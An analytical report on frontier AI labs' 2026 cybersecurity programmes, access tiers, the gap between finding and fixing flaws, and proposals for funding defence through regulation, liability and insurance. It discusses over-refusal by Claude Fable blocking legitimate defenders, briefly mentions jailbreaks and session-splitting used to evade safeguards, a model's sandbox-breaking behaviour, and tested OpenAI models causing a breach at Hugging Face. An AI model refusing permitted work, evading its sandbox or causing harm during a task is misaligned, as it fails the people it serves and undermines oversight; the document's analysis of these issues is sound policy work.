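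In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

A week later, Anthropic split the next version into Claude Fable, for general sale, and Claude Mythos, for Glasswing members. The American government soon suspended access to both under export controls because of a jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that both models were back by July 1 and that a new classifier in Fable blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases.

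In August, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos to scan their code through a product called Claude Security, without giving them direct access to the model (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

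OpenAI aimed for a larger group from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was relying less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them. OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals.

Individuals apply for trusted access by verifying their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's models refuse approved users' security requests less often. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, to a smaller group of vetted security companies and researchers. In May, it recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most security teams and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber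 for more specialised work.

### Who gets access

Anthropic moved towards a similar system in October, when it opened Mythos to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. The table shows the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
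| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details, describe their security work and declare that they have certain protections, such as access keys that expire within a week. Testing firms that want the Red Team tier need proof of competence, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the American government.

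Anthropic also requires data retention from most members, so it can watch for misuse after approving them. Vetting an organisation does not prevent unauthorised use of its access, as the Mythos Preview case showed.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that some organisations would not qualify because their main business was not defence, Anthropic could not verify them, or a government might force them to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible ways to limit misuse, but they favour established companies in countries that Anthropic trusts. A small hospital might qualify but have no security staff to use the model, so it would depend on a vendor with access.

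### What defenders have found

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks, according to Anthropic. SecurityWeek reports that Mozilla found 271 in its Firefox browser. Outsiders can't see much of this work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without saying how they found a flaw.

Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

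VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that 442 of the 93,450 recorded flaws it counted by November 9, about 0.5%, were credited to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of the 442, whereas a rate of 1.4% would give about six. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the review, doubts that the flaws are much use to attackers. But attackers would also exploit few of them if defenders were fixing them in time, so the low number does not show whether Glasswing is working.

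Garrity's main criticism is that so few of the flaws have been fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) reports more fixes on its disclosure dashboard.

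| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two accounts and finds that the figure of 629 counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. The figure of 217 counts only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, so 629 is the better estimate of how many have been fixed.

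VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives a rate of about 0.6%. But most of those findings had not been reported to maintainers, who therefore could not fix them. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported, which left nearly 4,500 without a known patch.

### Why finding outruns fixing

An AI model can search many programs for flaws at once, but people still do much of the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce each flaw and check whether an attacker could reach it. A maintainer then has to write a fix that does not break anything else, and users have to install it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings, but still calls human review the slowest step. The firms have confirmed thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported.

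Letting maintainers do the checking is one way to speed this up. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered projects free scans by its strongest models. The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them.

The drawback is the time maintainers must spend checking reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. If each report took four hours to check, all 45 would take 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work.

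Those results look much worse than the 94% of findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, but the firms count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. The results also come from only one project, which is a small sample. Even so, a maintainer who has to read every report will care more about how many are worth acting on than how many are technically correct.

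Severity ratings could help maintainers decide what to fix first, but only if they are selective. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Duplicates also waste time, and the ledger had more than 1,600 of them by November, up from two in September. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first.

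AI can find flaws and write fixes for them, but it is less reliable at writing fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely blocked every route an attacker could use while keeping the program working as before. Some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a maintainer cannot accept a patch just because it passes. The study covered only six difficult cases, so it does not show how the models do on ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better.

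Companies that scan their own code seem to patch flaws faster than open-source maintainers do. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports in seven months. A company can assign paid staff to fix its own product, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

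If maintainers made all 629 fixes after Glasswing began, they averaged about 90 a month. At that rate, they would need about four years to deal with the remaining reports. The rate should rise, since many of the reports are recent, but it would have to rise a lot for maintainers to finish before other companies have comparable models.

Money for more scanning will not remove this bottleneck. Anthropic's $100 million for Glasswing and the $35 million fund it announced in August both consist of Claude credits, though the August fund supports patching as well as scanning. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source groups. Credits can pay for drafting a patch, but not for the time a volunteer needs to review it.

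### When safeguards block defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested caused a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used an open-weight model instead.

An investigator may have to show a model the attacker's code and ask how it works, but an attacker who wants to improve the same code could ask almost the same question. A classifier given only the text cannot reliably distinguish the two requests, and a strict one will block both. An open-weight model running on the victim's own computers avoids this problem and keeps the evidence private.

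The labs know that their safeguards block some legitimate work. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios at the launch of Fable 5 that the company was being deliberately conservative. Anthropic reported that Fable passed a request to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor measure of how often security teams are blocked, because most people never ask about malware. If security staff accounted for 2% of sessions and Fable blocked something in every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

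Trusted access is meant to solve this, but it works best for organisations that apply before they need it. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense applications is too slow to help the victim of an attack as fast as those by ShinyHunters. Anthropic says approved users still run into some blocks.

Better classifiers would help everyone, including defenders who never apply for access. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety.

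Removing the safeguards altogether would be a mistake while hosted models are still ahead of open-weight ones. FAR.AI could not find a general-purpose jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, so the safeguards probably stop many attackers from using its best abilities. But that benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up, while the safeguards continue to hinder defenders who rely on hosted models.

### What the labs gain

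Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for the labs to control dangerous abilities and still make money from them. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company without such a model could be unable to match a competitor that has one.

Anthropic has not used this position to keep prices high. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed both models at $8 and $40, about a third of the Mythos Preview prices. The less restricted version costs the same as the one on general sale.

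Anthropic's control over other companies' products is more worrying. Its own Claude Security could use Mythos from August 21, when Anthropic was still working with partners to add the model to their products. In October, a security firm could apply to use Mythos in services that its own staff ran, but not in products that customers operated. By early December, Anthropic was accepting applications for some defensive products, provided customers could not direct the model or see its raw output. Each product needs separate approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

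These rules have a plausible safety purpose, since a customer who can instruct Mythos freely could use it to attack someone. They also mean that Anthropic both supplies security firms that compete with Claude Security and decides what those firms may sell. Early antivirus companies did not depend on Microsoft in this way.

OpenAI has reportedly held talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that reviews the security of other companies' software. The deal would give OpenAI people who can judge whether a flaw is real and how to fix it, and such people are scarcer than testing software like Promptfoo's. Customers would lose another independent source of advice on OpenAI's models.

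### Selling protection against their own models

The most serious charge against the labs is that they sell protection against a danger they are creating. Each stronger model makes attacks easier, which gives companies a reason to buy defence. The labs also bear little of the loss when an attack on someone else succeeds, whereas an insurer, which may also gain customers when people fear attacks, has to pay when one happens.

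Anthropic's answer is partly that the danger would arrive anyway. It says Mythos Preview's hacking skills come from its general ability to write and reason about code, and it expects rivals to catch up soon. The first point is persuasive, because it is hard to build a model that programs very well but doesn't understand programming errors. The second is less persuasive, because every lab can use it to justify moving quickly, and rivals can catch up faster by distilling models that Anthropic has released.

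Some also suspect that the labs exaggerate the threat to sell more. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was largely a marketing campaign. The suspicion is reasonable, since John McAfee's company profited from fear of the Michelangelo virus after he had greatly overestimated its spread. But outsiders can examine many of Anthropic's findings, whereas McAfee's forecast was hard to check beforehand. For each flaw in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the details, so anyone can later verify that it hasn't altered them. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, because it sells data about software flaws.

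The labs' best argument is that nobody else could have given defenders an early start. Only the developer has a model before its release and can decide to give the maintainers of Firefox or Linux access first. That justifies early access but not the labs taking over the rest of the work, since independent firms can check findings, repair software and investigate break-ins. Anthropic already relies on six such firms to check findings.

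A lab also shouldn't necessarily decide alone who gets early access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing. For now, Anthropic makes most of the decisions itself and shares those on the top tier with the American government. Government review makes it harder for Anthropic to favour its own customers, but gives power and water companies in other countries a new reason to worry about being left out.

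## Arguments over who will pay for enough defence

Anthropic's credits pay for finding flaws in open-source software, but nobody has agreed to pay volunteers to fix most of those flaws. Other defences also lack funding, because the people who could supply them often lose little when an attack succeeds. Under proposals to close the gap, the money would come from the organisations that attackers target, taxpayers and donors, the AI labs, or whoever a court holds responsible.

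### Defending the targets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, would put most of the effort into protecting targets. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. An attacker might use AI to read public profiles, choose a company employee and write that person a persuasive email, but a marketing firm might make the same requests. The malicious purpose appears only in the attacker's software, which joins the steps.

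They therefore want the main defences "downstream" of the model, where the attack has to succeed. Defences against phishing are email filters, browser warnings, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and trained staff. Defences against biological weapons include checks on people who order materials. These work whichever model the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses no AI. Some targets have good reason to pay for them. For example, a bank that must refund stolen money will buy fraud detection whether a person or an AI wrote the phishing email.

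Events since 2025 support only part of the argument. The Yemeni group did hide its rocket work from Claude by splitting it across many sessions. Narayanan and Kapoor also called the weakness of model safeguards inherent, but in July 2026 FAR.AI found no general-purpose jailbreak for two leading models. A provider can also recover some of the missing context by comparing many accounts.

Even perfect safeguards on hosted models would not stop someone from using an equally capable open-weight one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence.

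Their own view of how technology spreads, that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, suggests a difficulty. Hospitals and water companies have budgets to approve and old software to replace, while a criminal can adopt a new model the day it is released. Open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them by November.

Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reform, and do not assume that adaptation will happen by itself. The 2025 essay proposed early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. These proposals address the charge of complacency, but somebody has to fund the incentives. A bank will pay for its own defences, but a volunteer who maintains free software earns nothing from it to spend on security.

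### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, also doubts that governments can keep dangerous capabilities scarce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she observes that when a capability first appears, only a few companies can afford to build a model with it, but the cost then falls until many can. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer and wants society to use it to prepare.

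The lag between a capability appearing at the frontier and reaching open-weight models may be too short to build defences. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) warns that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. If a defence takes three years to build and the lag is three months, work has to begin 33 months before the capability appears at the frontier.

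Defenders can start early if they can predict a threat, and a restricted release such as Project Glasswing gives some of them extra time. The extra time helps most with software, because a company can sometimes patch a flaw within days. A country that orders protective equipment only after a dangerous biological capability appears will probably be too late.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to build defences without waiting for a particular threat. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Many tools help both sides, as Mythos does, so a fund for defence could end up helping attackers. Buterin's approach is more convincing for products with little offensive use, such as air filters.

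Buterin also helped to design quadratic funding, a method of deciding which public goods to support. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, whereas a project with a single $100 donation gets only $100. The formula favours defences that many people want, but someone still has to put the other $9,900 for the first project into a matching fund.

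Taxpayers will usually pay for the largest defence projects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends measures including DNA screening, early detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment, and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Anthropic has an interest in this, since public spending on resilience would reduce the harm done with its own products at little cost to the company. But the same measures would also protect people from other companies' models and from natural pandemics, which is a good reason to share the cost.

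### Creating demand by law

Governments can also create customers for defence by requiring companies to buy it. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a general scheme in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019):

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
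3. AI companies must buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators.

The private regulators would compete, so each would have a reason to invest in better and cheaper tests. They might also keep up with the technology more easily than a government agency could.

An AI company that could choose its regulator would prefer the least demanding one. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors reported many false readings when the plants they audited chose and paid them. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to check regulators' results and withdraw their licences. That could work for frequent failures, which the government can count, but it would work badly for catastrophes, because a lax regulator could go years without one.

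Anthropic deals with this problem more directly. It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, and that an industry fund could pay them. The arrangement that worked in Gujarat included both random assignment and central payment. But Anthropic offers these mostly as options. It firmly recommends that each large developer engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

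The framework would also bring business to ordinary security firms. Developers would have to regularly test the defences around their weights, including those against insiders, and many would probably hire outside firms to do it. Evaluators with access to models that lack safeguards would need strong security of their own.

Anthropic used to campaign mainly for softer measures, such as transparency laws. In June 2026 Amodei said these had felt like all that was possible, but Mythos Preview had since made the danger to cybersecurity undeniable. In November he set out five principles for a law and again rejected a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The plan includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the labs, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It would also require a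 lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and allow the government to block training or a release.

Amodei also describes how good practice can spread without a law. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that recruits know and care about, but it gives a company little reason to change if its recruits care mainly about pay. Amodei accepts that only a law can make every company comply.

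### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance but companies making small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million a year, and 20% at one that earns $5 million.

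Anthropic's framework would exempt smaller companies because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In October Sacks raised a further objection to a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He said the 10²⁵ threshold would eventually cover much smaller firms, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

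Training at a given scale gets cheaper every year, so a law that used a computing threshold alone could eventually cover start-ups, which would be a serious flaw. Under the June framework, a start-up that crossed the threshold would be exempt until it also had large revenue or a large research budget. An exempt start-up might still bear some of the cost if its investors or large customers expected it to follow the same rules.

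The exemption that protects start-ups also leaves smaller models uncovered, and these can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download and modify them. Covering every small developer would impose the costs Sacks warned about, but if they are all exempt, protection against their models has to come from downstream defences.

Anthropic may well gain from rules that its smaller rivals find expensive. But its framework would also expose Anthropic to fines that rise with its worldwide revenue and let the government block its models. A company seeking only an advantage over start-ups would be unlikely to propose those terms. Congress may take up the question soon. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for regulation to change when Democrats take control in January, although the White House may resist.

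### Making developers liable

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favours strict liability for some harms from AI, under which a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. A lab that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and can look for the cheapest way to do so without waiting for a regulator's instructions.

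However, a lab worth $100 billion that causes a $1 trillion catastrophe can pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that the developer was also risking a disaster.

Suppose a careless practice causes a $10 million accident 100 times as often as it causes a $1 trillion disaster. To make the developer pay for the whole risk, a court would have to add $10 billion, or 1,000 times the actual loss, to the damages for each small accident. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

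The court would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there are no similar past events from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If the disaster were a tenth as likely as the court assumed, the right addition would be $1 billion rather than $10 billion.

Victims of ordinary misuse would instead have trouble proving their case. A company that was broken into may never learn which model the hackers used, or whether they needed one. The developer of a hosted model may have logs that would help, but the developer of an open-weight model has none.

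Liability is more promising for frequent, traceable losses. Shifting the cost of counterfeit card fraud to American shops without chip terminals led many of them to buy the terminals. Anthropic wants companies to remain open to lawsuits under state law even if they comply with a federal safety regime, which would preserve an incentive to do more than the minimum.

### What cyber insurance achieved

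Companies that face liability usually buy insurance, and an insurer can demand precautions in return. Insurance against hacking offers the best evidence of how well this works.

For years, insurers demanded little security from the companies they covered. In a 2019 study of policies filed with American state regulators, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at RAND found that insurers asked applicants about their security but based prices heavily on company size. Some charged small businesses a flat rate. In 2021, researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had not improved security as much as its supporters had hoped.

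Heavy losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, made insurers stricter. The insurance broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to late 2021. Many insurers began to require two-factor authentication, protected backups, and detection software on every computer. These requirements probably improved security at companies that wanted cover, but the attacks gave those companies a reason to improve it anyway, so the insurers' effect is hard to isolate.

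Insurers also struggle to check what customers tell them. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had said on a questionnaire that it used two-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the company used it only to protect its firewall. This gave Travelers a reason to avoid paying, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

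Insurers also avoid losses that could hit many customers together. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, can expect about 100 claims a year if the claims are independent, but faces 10,000 at once if one event affects every customer. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

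### What insurers offer and exclude for AI

AI creates the same danger of simultaneous claims because thousands of businesses may rely on one model. Insurers have responded by selling narrow cover for AI failures and excluding AI from some broader policies.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by Lloyd's insurers, for losses from AI errors, such as when a chatbot performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The same year, the American start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined insurance for AI agents with a security standard and audits. Insurers have a better reason to test honestly than auditors who only collect a fee, because insurers have to pay for failures.

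Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude claims involving generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. A business could therefore lose cover it thought it had and need to buy a separate AI policy. That would create customers for specialists such as Armilla, though only among businesses that notice the exclusion.

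The labs are harder to insure. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. Because the payout is capped, an insurer providing such cover has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

### A formal model of safety investment

Tsoy's model of an AI supplier and its competing business customers, such as travel agencies, offers a way to compare some of these policies. Everyone in it maximises profit in this order:

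1. The supplier decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each business over the fee for using the model.
3. Each business decides how much extra safety training to do for itself.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

AI lowers a business's costs but adds accident costs, which fall as safety training increases. In the simplest case, doubling the training halves the accident cost. Each business then aims for a total safety level of √(*bA*/*λ*), where *b* is the size of the accident penalty, *A* is how strongly higher costs reduce the business's profit, and *λ* is the price of training.

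Suppose the formula gives 100. If the supplier's training provides 60, each business adds 40. If the supplier raises that to 80, each business adds only 20, and the product is no safer. The supplier makes the product safer only by providing more than 100.

With more rivals, each business sells less, so it gains less from making its sales safer and sets a lower target. If the products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that going from two businesses to ten lowers the target by about a third. Each of the ten still aims for twice the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit, because safety also helps a business win customers from its rivals.

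The supplier has the opposite problem, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit of its training. If it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and half of its effort carries over (*ρ* = 0.5 in the model), it does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the businesses make up the difference, their products are just as safe, but each pays to repeat work the supplier could have done once. With enough businesses to charge, the supplier may do all the training itself. Total safety can therefore fall as the first competitors enter and rise again when there are many.

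These results suggest that laws requiring AI labs to provide more safety may not make the finished product safer. In the example, requiring the supplier to provide 80 instead of 60 saves the businesses money but leaves safety at 100. A minimum of 120 for the finished product would raise it. Larger fines would too, since making the accident penalty four times as large would double the target to 200. Subsidies also help without reducing profits, but the government has to fund them. Rules that are too strict could drive the supplier out of the market or lead businesses to stop using AI.

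Tsoy finds similar results if the supplier is also liable for accidents, but other assumptions matter more. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a simpler cost formula and no competition between businesses, weak regulation could make AI less safe. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and a single supplier, so his main results cannot show whether competition between Anthropic and OpenAI makes either of them careless. Accidents in his model become steadily rarer with more training, whereas attackers look for whatever weakness remains.

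For hacking and biological weapons, the most important assumption is that the businesses using the AI pay for its accidents. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a stranger, the travel agencies lose nothing, so *b* is zero for that harm. The formula gives a target of zero however hard the agencies compete, and the supplier cannot charge them for protection they do not need. Liability or a fine would raise *b*. A minimum standard could work even if *b* is zero, but only if a regulator could measure safety against misuse well enough to enforce the standard.
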